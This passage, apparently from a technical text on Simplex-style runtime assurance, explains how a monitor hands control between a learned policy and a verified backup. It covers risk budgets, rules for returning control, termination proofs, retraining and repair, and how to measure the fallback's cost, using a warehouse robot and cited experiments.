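The real risk can exceed the budget, as a two-step run with a budget of 10 per cent shows. The advisor could stay safe with certainty, but the unverified controller proposes an action that leaves the safe set immediately in 5 per cent of cases. Otherwise, the action leads with equal probability to a good state, from which the advisor is always safe, or a bad state, from which the advisor fails 10 per cent of the time. The supervisor calculates a safety probability of 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.9025 and accepts the action. In the good state, it accepts a second action with a 5 per cent risk, because 0.95 × 0.95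 is also 0.9025. In the bad state, it leaves control to the advisor. The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.879, which makes the real risk 12.1 per cent.

The supervisor can close the gap by calculating how much each accepted action raises the risk above the advisor's, and adding these increases to the advisor's risk at the start. The probability of a violation equals the average total, so if the total never exceeds ρ on any path, neither does that probability. In the example, the first action adds 9.75 percentage points, so the supervisor rejects the second. The drawback is that the total doesn't fall after a lucky outcome.

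The advisor only keeps the machine safe and leaves the task to the unverified controller. For a subtask contract, designers could also count "the deadline has passed and the box isn't at the dock" as leaving the safe set. The backward calculation would then minimise the probability of failing the subtask, and the budget for carrying could be 5 per cent or less. This is practical only for small problems, because even the room, with its single variable, needed a grid of 2,000 cells. The guarantee also covers only the grid model, so the error from rounding the real state to a cell has to be added.

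### Progress on average

The progress test in the carrying contract requires the route to get shorter in every five-second block. A good policy may fail this test by chance, for example when it backs away from an obstacle. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, give a bound that requires progress only on average. They study software agents, which are language models that act through a supervising program called the harness, but the argument applies to any controller.

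Let *V* be a progress measure that is never negative and is zero at the goal. Suppose the system always stays within its limits and, whatever has happened so far, *V* falls by at least ν per step on average until the system reaches the goal. The expected number of steps is then at most

*V*₀/ν,

where *V*₀ is the starting value. The reasoning is the same as for the contract's step bound, with averages in place of fixed amounts. For the 20-metre route and an average of 0.08 metres per tenth of a second, the bound is again about 25 seconds.

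An expected time gives only a weak guarantee of meeting a deadline. If the average is 25 seconds, at most 25/120 of the runs, about 21 per cent, can take longer than 120 seconds. The limit on speed gives a much better bound. If the route can get longer or shorter by at most 0.15 metres per step, then by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result on sums of bounded random steps, the probability of still being on the way after 40 seconds is at most 0.03 per cent.

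The condition "whatever has happened so far" is the difficult part. A policy that stalls permanently in one run out of twenty doesn't meet it, because the average progress from the stalled state is zero. The policy and the backup together can meet it if the monitor detects every stall. Designers then have to choose a measure that also falls while the backup is running. Route length would not work for a backup that first drives back to the last known position, but an estimate of the remaining time might.

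A monitor cannot observe an average in a single run, since one bad step may be due to chance. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) develops a monitor for conditions of this type (a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current one). The monitor checks at fixed intervals and limits the probability, across all checks together, that it raises an alarm before the expected decrease has failed in some interval.

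This guarantee is useful, but it does not bound *f* in the success formula. A policy may lose expected progress for one interval, for instance while it turns round in the aisle, and still reach the dock. The alarm is then correct by the monitor's definition, but it interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Designers still have to measure how often this happens.

All these figures depend on assumptions about the sensors, the disturbances and the range of actions the policy may propose. Zhong and Zhu allow for these assumptions failing over a fixed number of steps. Suppose the probability that some assumption fails at step *t* is at most ε*ₜ*, whatever has happened before. A system that starts in a region proven safe under the assumptions can leave its limits only if an assumption fails, so the probability of leaving within *H* steps is at most the sum of the first *H* values of ε*ₜ*. This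 bound again does not require independence.

The same allowance works for the delivery. If an assumption fails with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per second, the 300 seconds before the lorry leaves lower the success probability by at most 0.3 percentage points, from 0.980 to 0.977. At 1 in 1,000 the allowance is 30 points. At 1 in 300 it reaches 100 points and the bound is no longer useful, which happens at any constant nonzero rate if the period is long enough.

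Zhong and Zhu insist that ε*ₜ* needs an independent justification and can't just be the failure frequency from one experiment. They also exclude failures that nobody modelled. If the designers forgot that cold weather weakens the gripper, they have no probability to add to the sum, and the model is wrong until they include the effect.

Zhong and Zhu's experiment shows how much a conditional result can leave out. They ran 450 simulated episodes of a language model updating records, under each of four versions of the harness. In 428 of them the model's proposals stayed within the assumed range, and with the full harness all 428 finished without a violation. When they removed the information about which database was currently in charge, the harness still caused no violations in those episodes, but it completed none of them, because waiting was the only action that was safe in every case. In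 the other 22 episodes, nearly 5 per cent, the model's proposals left the assumed range and the guarantee didn't apply.

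## Handing control back to the learned policy

The formula for a subtask's success assumes that the backup, once in control, finishes the subtask. A single reflection on the lens can then make the robot cover the rest of its route at the backup's slower pace. Returning control to the learned policy, known as reverse switching, avoids this delay but adds a new way to fail, because control can keep switching between the two without the robot ever arriving.

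### Why early designs never returned control

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original Simplex designs disabled a controller after an unrecoverable action until someone re-enabled it by hand. This suited software upgrades, because a new program that broke the plant's requirements probably had a bug that would still be there if the program ran again.

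A learned policy often fails because of where the robot is. Suppose the carrying policy stalls on a patch of shiny floor 14 metres from the dock, and the progress test calls the backup at second 10. The backup needs 10 seconds to start and 4 seconds per metre, so it may not reach the dock until second 76. If it instead drives 4 metres to get past the patch and hands back control at second 36, the policy can cover the last 10 metres by second 46. If the policy stalls again at once, the backup needs 50 more seconds to reach the dock, which is still well within the deadline at second 120.

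Before returning control to the learned policy, the decision module must allow another 10 seconds for the backup to start, in case it has to take over again. If the module waited until the last safe moment to call the backup, it has no spare time for a second start, and it can return control only if the backup drives faster than its guaranteed speed.

Returning control to the policy can also make success less likely. With the monitor and backup from the earlier calculation, returning control helps only if the policy would succeed at least 84 per cent of the time from the state in which it regains control. If the backup never fails, returning control can save time but cannot make success more likely, because each new attempt by the policy risks a late alarm.

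### What one-way switching costs

In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) used a driving simulator to measure how much travel time is lost when control never returns to the learned policy. Their learned policy steers by camera images, and the simulator's autopilot serves as the backup. They ran each arrangement 30 times on each of four tracks. The table gives median travel times in seconds when all sensors worked.

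| Track | Policy alone | Backup alone | No return | Return judged one step ahead | Planned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | Failed every run | 253 | 251 | 129 | 152 |
| Suburb | 92 | Failed every run | Failed every run | 108 | 111 |
| Freeway | 291 | 607 | 565 | 427 | 362 |
| Tunnel and city | 85 | 186 | 146 | 117 | 106 |

When control never returned to the learned policy, the car was nearly as slow as the backup on two tracks. On the suburban track, the supposedly safe backup never finished, so the system with one-way switching failed every time, while the learned policy alone failed only once in 30 runs.

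Luo and colleagues propose planning the return to the learned policy. They treat the two directions of switching differently because only the switch to the backup is urgent. For that switch, a neural network trained on simulated drives estimates each controller's speed and collision risk, and the car uses the controller with the better balance of the two. For the return, a tree search simulates possible futures over the next three road sections, including changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults. The search applies a penalty that grows with the number of switches so far. The system also forbids returns at intersections, in roundabouts and during lane changes.

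The search took just under a second on average with 500 simulated futures. The delay does little harm because the backup keeps driving during the search. The car switched 6.25 times per run on average with 100 futures and 3.33 times with 2,000.

The advantage of planning is clearest when a fault persists. Luo and colleagues blocked the centre camera at a random moment and left it blocked. Under the rule that looked one step ahead, 33 of 120 runs failed because the system kept returning control to a policy whose camera was still blocked. With planned returns, only 6 failed, all on the suburban track, where the backup always fails. When the blockage came and went, 21 runs failed under the one-step rule and 3 with planned returns.

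Luo and colleagues concede that their approach is not verifiable. Their backup also has no proof, and it does not run alongside the policy. It needs a warm-up phase before it takes over, and a Simplex guarantee would have to account for that delay.

### Switching without getting anywhere

Suppose a reflection makes the carrying policy drive 2 metres back along the aisle before the progress test fails. The backup takes over, regains 1 metre and hands control back, because the robot is well inside the recoverable region. The policy then drives back another 2 metres. Every state is recoverable, yet the box gets a metre further from the dock each time. In the warehouse, the deadline test ends this cycle because it doesn't let the backup hand control back to the policy once the backup needs all the remaining time. A system that only tests for safety could repeat the cycle forever.

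Designers have three common remedies, and they solve different problems.

| Condition for a return | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The backup has had control for a minimum time | Rapid switching | A slow loop in which the policy loses more than the backup regains |
| The state is further from danger than the one that triggered the switch | Rapid switching at the edge of the recoverable region | A loop between the two thresholds |
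| The backup has made a required amount of progress | A loop without progress, if the requirement exceeds the largest possible loss | A long stay with the backup |

A minimum stay is the easiest rule to implement. In the example, the backup needs 10 seconds to start and 8 to regain 2 metres, so a stay of 25 seconds would normally be enough. But the clock also runs while the backup waits for a person to leave the aisle, so the backup could hand back control after 25 seconds without having moved.

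Phan and colleagues use separate thresholds for switching to the backup and back in a simulated rover that must avoid obstacles. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The policy regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap of 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can travel in five control steps, so the next few steps cannot trigger another switch.

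They also give a general version of this rule, which requires the state to be far enough from the nearest state that would trigger a switch. The printed formula uses the largest distance to such a state instead of the smallest, so read literally, it would allow a return right at the boundary.

Their other rule simulates the policy for a fixed number of steps and returns control if no switch to the backup would follow. It considers only what the policy would do, so it is less cautious than the rule in *SOTER*, which requires the machine to be safe for the next two periods whatever any controller does. However, the simulation needs a good model of the machine, and if it tests only for safety, a policy that harmlessly stands still would pass.

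Phan and colleagues point out that the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety, because the decision module keeps testing every action and a bad return only leads to another switch to the backup. To ensure that the system reaches its goal, though, the rule has to compare the progress the policy can lose with the progress the backup regains.

### The debt rule

Heydari Shahna and colleagues use a monitor that detects a bad action only after the robot has carried it out, by checking whether a progress measure *V* fell enough. The rejected action may therefore have already raised *V*. They call this increase the debt, and the backup must lower *V* by more than the largest possible debt before the policy may act again.

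Let *S*ⱼ be the value of *V* when the backup takes over for the *j*th time, *L* the largest increase that a rejected action can cause, and *G* the required gain, with *G* greater than *L*. The policy regains control only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The state lies in the region where the policy's certificate applies.
2. The state also lies in a region from which the designers have certified a return.
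3. *V* is at most *S*ⱼ − *G*.
4. The backup has had control for a minimum number of steps.

The bound on the number of switches follows from the third condition. When the backup hands back, *V* is at most *S*ⱼ − *G*. Every action that the monitor then accepts lowers *V* further. The action that it finally rejects raises *V* by at most *L*, so the next takeover starts at

*S*ⱼ₊₁ ≤ *S*ⱼ − *G* + *L* = *S*ⱼ − (*G* − *L*).

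Each takeover therefore starts at least *G* − *L* lower than the one before. If *V* never exceeds *V*ₘₐₓ and cannot be negative, the number of takeovers is at most

1 + ⌊*V*ₘₐₓ/(*G* − *L*)⌋.

Each takeover adds at most one switch to the backup and one back, so the total number of switches is at most twice this figure. The step bound on *V* makes each of the policy's turns finite, and the theorem assumes that the backup reaches either a permitted return or the goal in finite time. The robot therefore reaches its goal after finitely many turns of finite length.

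In the warehouse, *V* is the length of the remaining route, at most 21 metres, and the monitor tests it ten times a second. At the speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, a rejected action can lose at most 0.15 metres of progress. If the backup must gain 2.15 metres before handing back control, each takeover starts at least 2 metres closer to the dock than the last, so there can be at most 11. A smaller requirement would let the policy return sooner but allow more switches.

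The five-second progress test in the carrying contract allows a much larger loss, because the robot could drive away from the dock for all five seconds and lose 7.5 metres. The backup must therefore gain more than 7.5 metres before handing back control. If designers set the required gain to 9.5 metres, a backup that takes over within 9.5 metres of the dock can never hand back control because the remaining route is too short, so it finishes the delivery itself.

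The rule limits the number of switches but does not guarantee that the deadline is met. If the backup takes 10 seconds to start, eleven takeovers would use 110 of the 120 seconds on startup, when the backup isn't moving. The deadline test is therefore still needed.

### What the debt experiments show

Heydari Shahna and colleagues compared five arrangements in 20 simulated runs each, with the same starting points and disturbances.

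| Arrangement | Runs that reached the goal | Returns of control | Returns that broke the debt rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 20 | – | – |
| Backup alone | 20 | – | – |
| Return with the debt rule | 20 | 320 | 0 |
| Return without it | 18 | 796 | 742 |
| No return | 0 | – | – |

The two failed runs without the rule ended because the supervisor found no controller it was allowed to use, which is not evidence of a collision. The difference in arrivals is only weak evidence that the rule helps, because if two failures were spread at random among the 40 runs with returns, both would be in runs without the rule about one time in four. The 0 in the last column shows only that the software enforced the rule. The drop from 796 returns to 320 is more informative because it means much less switching for the same task.

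The policy reached the goal in all 20 runs by itself, so the supervisor had no failures to prevent. The experiment shows that the debt rule can limit the harm a strict monitor does to a good policy, but it did not test whether the rule helps a policy that fails.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues don't use the last row to argue for returning control, although it appears to support doing so strongly. The supervisor's stopping rule ended all 20 runs in that arrangement, so the counts cannot separate the rule's effect from the effect of never returning control. They also warn that the backup's 20 successes from the normal starting points don't show that it would succeed from the states in which the policy leaves the robot.

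The 6,000-kilogram robot ran 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground. The backup took over eight times, and each time it met the debt rule and returned control to the learned policy. With only eight recoveries, the true success rate could be as low as 63 per cent, and success here means that control was returned, not that the robot reached its goal.

The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of the state, a proven bound on the debt and valid certificates for both controllers. Heydari Shahna and colleagues state that their experiments do not verify these conditions for the machines they tested. One plotted run shows an increase in *V* after a rejected action, but they present it as an observation, not a bound. Applying the guarantee to the real robot would require justified limits on the model's errors and a way to account for errors in the state estimate.

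### Proving that a Simplex program terminates

A designer can also limit switching without any progress measure. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* treats Simplex as a computer program and proves statements of the form

*A* : [*P*] α [*Q*] : *G*.

Here α is the program, and *G* now stands for the guarantee, not the required gain. The statement means that if α starts in a state satisfying *P* and the assumption *A* holds throughout, then α finishes, *G* holds throughout, and *Q* holds at the end. A weaker version, partial correctness, doesn't claim that α finishes.

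A fallback without return is easy to handle in this logic. The unverified controller runs as long as a condition *C* holds, and then the backup runs to its end. The proof must show that the backup works from the state in which *C* fails. With a return, the backup runs only as long as another condition *C*′ holds. The proof must also show that when *C*′ fails, the state satisfies the unverified controller's starting condition and *C* holds again.

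These proofs establish only partial correctness, because the program might alternate between the two controllers forever. The paper gives two designs that prevent this.

The program adds one to a counter each time the backup starts. Control can return to the policy only while the counter is at most *N*, so the policy gets at most *N* further chances. After that, the condition for staying with the backup is always true, and the backup runs until it finishes. The counter also provides the limit on attempts that a carrying backup needs if it puts the box back on the shelf.

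**A timer** can limit the number of returns to the learned policy. The backup must keep control for at least ε seconds each time, and no return is allowed after a fixed time *T*, so at most *T*/ε returns are possible. In continuous time, both rules are necessary. Without the cutoff, switching could continue indefinitely, and without the minimum stay, infinitely many ever-shorter turns could fit before *T*. A robot that decides once per control period can switch only finitely many times before *T*, so it needs only the cutoff.

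With a 120-second deadline and a 90-second backup, *T* would be second 29, the latest safe moment to switch to the backup. A minimum stay of five seconds would then allow at most five returns to the policy. The cutoff only blocks returns, so if the policy has control at second 29 and stalls, the deadline test still has to trigger the switch to the backup.

Neither design measures progress. A counter with *N* = 3 forces the backup to finish after the third return even if the policy was getting closer to the dock each time. However, designers don't need a measure *V* or a bound on the debt. Both designs also assume that each controller finishes if it runs without interruption, which nobody can guarantee for an unverified policy without a progress test or a deadline.

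The paper's driving experiments use separate thresholds and no counter or timer. The proof for the complete system, including its unverified controller, covers only partial correctness. In simulation, a car had to pull over and stop on the hard shoulder. When another car braked, control passed from the goal-reaching backup to the one that only avoids collisions. In one run, the goal-reaching backup regained control at 3.5 seconds and merged in front of another car as originally planned. In another run, the braking lasted longer, and the goal-reaching backup merged behind that car after regaining control. Without a return to the goal-reaching backup, the car would have stayed safe but probably missed its stopping place both times.

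### Retraining the policy while the backup drives

Limiting how often control returns to the policy doesn't improve the policy. An unchanged deterministic policy will propose the same action again in the same state. Maderbacher and colleagues respond to a rejected action by enlarging the recoverable region or patching the backup, so the action may be accepted next time. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues changes the policy instead.

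While the backup is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions, but the machine doesn't carry them out. A simulation computes the result of each proposed action one step ahead. An action that would have triggered the switch to the backup receives a large penalty, and any other action receives a reward based on its performance. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these examples to update the policy at every step until the backup returns control.

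Phan and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty on an inverted pendulum. They trained some policies in the usual protected way, replacing every unrecoverable action with a safe one and training on the replacement. These policies took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while policies trained on their own penalised mistakes took none. Keeping a policy's errors out of its training may therefore leave it dependent on the supervisor.

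For the rover, Phan and colleagues ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting points. The backup took over in 456 runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 steps, which produced the same number of updates. They then tested the policy without the backup from 1,000 random starting points.

| Policy | Reached the target | Would have triggered a switch | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 865 | 100 | 35 |
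| After about 20,000 updates | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| After about 50,000 updates | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| After about 71,000 updates | 970 | 8 | 22 |

Continuing the initial training for 3 million more steps helped less than these 71,000 online updates, probably because online training concentrates on the states where the policy gets into trouble. Timeouts rose before they fell, so a policy that triggers fewer alarms may just be more hesitant for a while.

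In a second simulation, a policy controlled the insulin supply of a patient with diabetes, and the backup switched the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the first policy. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained policy never did. The backup intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. They report 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 interventions that each led to retraining.

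Both results come from simulations that used the same model for training and testing, and the rover's obstacles never moved. If the real floor is more slippery than the modeled one, the policy will learn the wrong behavior from the simulated steps.

Retraining leaves the recoverable region valid, but engineers have to measure the policy's success rate again and recalibrate any learned failure predictor. If every robot retrains its own copy, the sequential test for a fleet-level breach would combine results from many different policies. A warehouse operator might therefore prefer to collect the examples during operation, retrain one policy centrally and measure it again before release.

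### Repairing the policy offline

Retraining changes a network everywhere, so it can remove one failure and introduce another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the faulty decisions. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each. These controllers are networks that engineers can train in the usual way and then translate exactly into a logic circuit, so a repair is a local patch to the circuit.

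Blocking the last action before an accident is not enough, because the mistake may lie further back. ReachECO therefore searches backwards:

1. It computes boxes that contain all states the machine could reach, one control step at a time.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, it looks for another action there that keeps the machine safe.
3. If no such action exists, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the machine safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it succeeds or arrives at the starting states.
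4. It combines the changes it has found, since two of them may require different actions in the same cell, and resumes checking from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that a repaired controller is safe if the model contains the machine's true behaviour. If the search tries every available action, it also finds a repair whenever one exists within the accuracy of the computed boxes. If it reaches the starting states without finding a repair, it returns "unknown". They report repairing unsafe controllers in simulations of cruise control, docking and driving a car.

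Such a repair normally starts from a failed verification, which is only partly equivalent to a breach during operation. If nobody had verified the policy, engineers can start from the recorded breach, and a patch may remove the cause. If the policy had passed verification and still broke its contract, either the model used to verify it or the sensors must be wrong, and repairing the policy with the same model would not fix the problem.

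A patch changes the robot's decisions only in the patched cells, but those decisions can take it to different places, from which the policy may succeed less often. Engineers would have to measure the subtask's 0.95 success rate again, although they could concentrate on runs that pass through a patched cell. The method also needs a model of the machine and a manageable number of cells, so it suits driving to the shelf better than gripping a soft box with camera guidance.

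## Testing the fallback and measuring its cost

After engineers patch or retrain a policy, they have to measure its success rate again. They should also retest the fallback, because a monitor that suited the old policy may interrupt the new one more often than necessary, and every interruption switches to a slower controller. The tests have to show how much the fallback slows the subtask when the policy works and whether it rescues the subtask when the policy fails.

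### What to measure

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Time under backup control | Seconds with the backup in charge, divided by all the seconds the robot works |
| False alarms | Share of successful policy runs in which a silent monitor would have switched |
| Slower completion | Completion times with and without the fallback, from the same starting states |
| Lost reward | Total reward in the same pairs of runs |
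| Computing load | Longest time per decision on the robot's own computer under full load |
| Building and certifying | Engineers' hours and test runs before first use, and again after each change |

Engineers can't count false alarms while the backup is taking over, because a run that the backup finished doesn't show what the policy would have done. Instead, they can have the monitor record when it would have switched and leave the policy in control. If a failed run could hurt someone, they have to do this in simulation or on a closed test site.

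Lost reward can include things that completion time misses, such as energy use or how roughly the robot handles the box. Hobbs and colleagues describe a measure that needs no reward, which is the difference between the policy's command and the one the machine carried out, either at each moment or added up over the run. It is easy to log, but it counts every change as a loss, even when the backup's command was better.

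Computing load also leads to lost time. The warehouse robot covers 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second at top speed, so if its decision module takes a tenth of a second longer, it must switch 15 centimetres earlier. Timing measurements on an idle computer are of little use, since Desai and colleagues' drone crashed only when its computer ran the safe controller too late.

The effort of building a fallback is the hardest to compare. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule afresh for each system. The warehouse robot needs three rules, three backups and three recoverable regions. The safety proof still holds after each retraining, so the work benefits several versions of a policy.

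### The time per subtask

Suppose that in the warehouse the switch to the backup happens at second 15 on average, and the backup then takes 70 seconds. A failure that the monitor misses or detects too late runs until the deadline at second 120. The alarm rates are the same as in the probability calculation.

| What happens | Share of runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The policy finishes without an alarm | 0.9025 | 20 s |
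| A false alarm, then the backup | 0.0475 | 85 s |
| A timely alarm, then the backup | 0.045 | 85 s |
| A failure with a late alarm or none | 0.005 | 120 s |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives a mean of about 26.5 seconds. Without the fallback, 95 per cent of runs take 20 seconds and the rest run to the deadline, for a mean of 25 seconds. The fallback therefore adds about 1.5 seconds per subtask on average.

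That figure is the average time that false alarms add minus the average time that timely alarms save. False alarms add 65 seconds to 4.75 per cent of runs, or 3.1 seconds per run on average. Timely alarms save 35 seconds in 4.5 per cent of runs, or 1.6 seconds per run, because a failed run no longer continues until the deadline. If the designers could cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, the fallback would add no time on average. Reducing late and missing alarms matters more for the success probability, because they cause most of the remaining failures.

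The mean also doesn't show how much longer runs take when they involve a switch. Only about one run in eleven switches to the backup, but these runs are so long that the backup is in control for 24 per cent of the robot's working time. A schedule that allowed 27 seconds per subtask would be too short for all of them.

### Why the comparison needs two baselines

| Arrangement | Subtask succeeds | Mean time per subtask | Successful deliveries per hour |
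|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.950 | 25.0 s | 43 |
| Backup alone | 0.980 | 70.0 s | 16 |
| Policy with fallback | 0.993 | 26.5 s | 45 |

The last column is calculated assuming that a failed subtask ends the delivery and that the robot starts the next one at once. Under that assumption, the policy with its fallback completes slightly more deliveries than the policy alone, although it is slower per subtask, because fewer deliveries fail halfway. If the robot had to wait five minutes for somebody to clear up each failed delivery, the policy alone would complete 27 deliveries an hour and the policy with its fallback 41.

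Leaving out either baseline can make a bad fallback look good. Suppose the monitor is so sensitive that it raises an alarm at the start of every run. A designer who compares only with the policy will see the success rate rise from 0.95 to 0.98, but miss that the robot is always running its backup, which takes 70 seconds per subtask. Conversely, a designer who compares only with the backup will credit the fallback with a drop from 70 seconds to 26.5 that comes entirely from the policy.

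Testing the backup alone shows how much worse it is than the learned policy. Some loss is expected, since Zheng and colleagues describe the safe controller as one that deliberately gives up capability and optimality so that engineers can analyse it. In the simulations of the debt rule, however, the backup reached the goal in every run by itself. A designer who sees such a result should ask whether the learned policy is fast enough to justify the rest of the system.

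### Learning when to switch

A decision module can be safe and still call the backup far too often, so some researchers have used reinforcement learning to optimise the switching rule.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a switch between an ordinary autopilot and a backup for a simulated six-rotor drone. The autopilot flew the drone along a planned path inside a box-shaped zone, but random wind pushed it out in about a quarter of flights. The backup cut the rotors and opened a parachute, so control never returned to the autopilot. In training, the switch received a penalty of 1 if the drone left the zone and an adjustable penalty for opening the parachute.

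The parachute made training difficult, as any one-way backup would, because a learner has to try actions at random. If it opens the parachute at random in only one step out of 200, about 92 per cent of 500-step flights end under the parachute, and the learner rarely sees a completed mission. Lazarus and colleagues avoided this by starting training with flights under a simple hand-written rule, which opens the parachute when the drone comes within a set distance of the edge.

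That rule was also their baseline. They varied the rule's distance and the learned switch's penalty, then plotted how often each version opened the parachute against how often the drone stayed inside the zone. They report that the learned switch was consistently better. But they give only a curve for one simulated mission, without counts of violations or the share of time the autopilot was in control, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

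*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) simulates a vehicle that must follow a leader without hitting it. The switch receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the untrusted controller is in charge. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.995 per step, so their total can never exceed 200. The penalty for a collision is 200 divided by the discount at the end of the run, or about 1,485 for a run of 400 steps. Even at the last step, this penalty outweighs all the rewards the run could collect, so a total of zero or more means the switch avoided every collision.

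Miller and colleagues compared the learned switch with one that computes the states the vehicle could reach and switches to the backup if any of them is forbidden. The table shows the share of time the untrusted controller was in control, averaged over 100 randomised runs per scenario.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachability switch |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind another car on a straight road | 65.3% | 19.5% |
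| Vehicle behind a leader that drives in circles | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle in the way | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft behind a leader, among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft behind a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned switch did worse in two of the five scenarios, which Miller and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. But it was usually much faster, taking 3 to 7 milliseconds per decision, while the reachability switch took up to 193 milliseconds for one aircraft and up to 876 for four. The warehouse robot, at top speed, would travel 1.3 metres in 876 milliseconds.

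Neither switch allowed a collision in these runs, but 100 collision-free runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3 per cent. In separate tests from fixed starting positions, a third switch based on plain simulation failed in two of three car-following runs, and the reachability switch failed in one. The reachability switch's failure is surprising because Miller and colleagues derived an exact recoverable set for the car scenario and prove that a switch based on such a set is safe from any start inside it. The run may have begun outside the set.

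The percentages are also a poor guide to how well the vehicle stayed close behind the leader, which was its job. More time under the untrusted controller is useful only if that controller does the job better. In the circling scenario, the reachability switch hardly used the untrusted controller, yet the vehicle's mean distance from the leader was 99 units, compared with 177 with the learned switch. On the straight road, Miller and colleagues also trained a switch that was rewarded for staying in a zone behind the leader. The untrusted controller's share fell from 65.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the vehicle followed slightly more closely.

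Neither experiment used a learned policy as the untrusted controller, and both used a learned decision module, the part that Simplex requires engineers to trust. Lazarus and colleagues limited their switch to weighted sums of nine quantities, such as speed, wind and distance to the edge, so that engineers could verify it. Miller and colleagues used neural networks with more than 500,000 parameters. Their argument about rewards holds for a given starting state, and with a larger penalty it also holds for machines whose behaviour is partly random. For other starting states, only the test runs provide evidence. A learned switch is also specific to one untrusted controller, so engineers would have to retrain it whenever they retrained the policy.

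Rewarding time under the policy causes another problem if the task has to end. Miller and colleagues give a three-state example in which the untrusted controller collects reward and only the safe controller reaches the goal. Waiting one more round to switch always earns a little more, so no switching rule is the best one. In the warehouse, the deadline removes this problem because it leaves only finitely many times to switch.

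### Optimising around a fixed safety test

Research from 2026 mostly keeps the safety test and optimises the rest. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that simulate the policy for a while, then the backup, and let the policy act if the simulated path is safe. Model predictive shielding simulates the policy for only one period, while gatekeeper tries several durations and uses the longest one that gives a safe path.

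For example, a robot may have to cross a forklift lane without ever stopping in it. At the edge of the lane, shielding checks whether the robot could drive on for a tenth of a second and then brake safely. That would leave it stopped in the lane, so shielding calls the backup and the robot never crosses. Gatekeeper can check a longer plan, such as driving on for three seconds and then braking. That plan ends on the far side, so the robot may cross. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where shielding does.

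The extra freedom depends on predicting three seconds of the policy's behaviour, which ordinary Simplex doesn't need. If the policy stalls in the middle of the lane, contrary to the prediction, the robot is left standing where it must not stop. Designers could avoid this by storing the predicted path and having a trusted controller follow it.

A safety filter normally chooses the safe action closest to the policy's proposal, but the smallest correction now can lead to bigger ones later, for example when a drone flies straight at an obstacle until it has to swerve. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the total correction still to come. Their filter prefers actions after which this estimate falls by at least the size of the current correction. It chooses only among safe actions, so a bad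 estimate can lead to more correction than necessary but cannot cause a collision as long as the filter's model of the system is right.

Each correction is at most the fall in the estimate at that step, plus a small tolerance and any excess that the filter records. Summed over all steps, the total correction is therefore at most the starting estimate minus the final estimate, plus all the tolerances and excesses. In a simulation of a simplified drone with two fixed obstacles, the method halved the total correction over 100 new starting points, and three separately trained networks gave similar results. The original controller was a hand-written formula, so the gain with a learned policy is still unknown.

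*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a policy that chooses both its next command and how long to hold it, with a fixed switching rule in place during training. If a simple model predicts that a critical angle will pass a threshold, a backup designed in advance takes over and decides again after the shortest permitted interval. The threshold lies below the angle at which the backup would need more force than the motors can deliver. A policy trained this way can learn to avoid the switch, but it may also come to depend on it, as Phan and colleagues found with policies trained under protection.

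### An acceptance test

Ordinary test runs exercise a fallback too rarely. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fallback works at least 98 per cent of the time, engineers would need to see 149 rescues and no failures. Timely alarms after real failures occur in 4.5 per cent of the warehouse runs, so collecting 149 would take about 3,300 runs. It is quicker to cause breaches deliberately, starting with one fault for each condition in the contract.

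| Condition | Injected fault | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The robot starts 21 metres from the dock | The carrying policy never gets control |
| Grip | The gripper loosens during the drive | The module calls the backup within 0.3 seconds |
| People | A dummy moves to within two metres | The robot stands still within one second |
| Progress | The policy's speed command drops to zero | The module calls the backup within six seconds |
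| Deadline | The same, with the progress test switched off | The module calls the backup by second 29 |
| Exit | The picking policy reports success with an empty gripper | The carrying policy never gets control |
| Sensors | Someone unplugs the force sensor | The same as for a loose grip |

The 0.3 seconds allow for a monitor that waits for three bad readings in a row. In the deadline row, the progress test must be off, or it would call the backup first and hide a broken deadline test. Some of these tests belong on the real robot, because a simulation may leave out effects such as wheel slip. Jäger and colleagues also injected faults to test whether their Simplex system stays safe.

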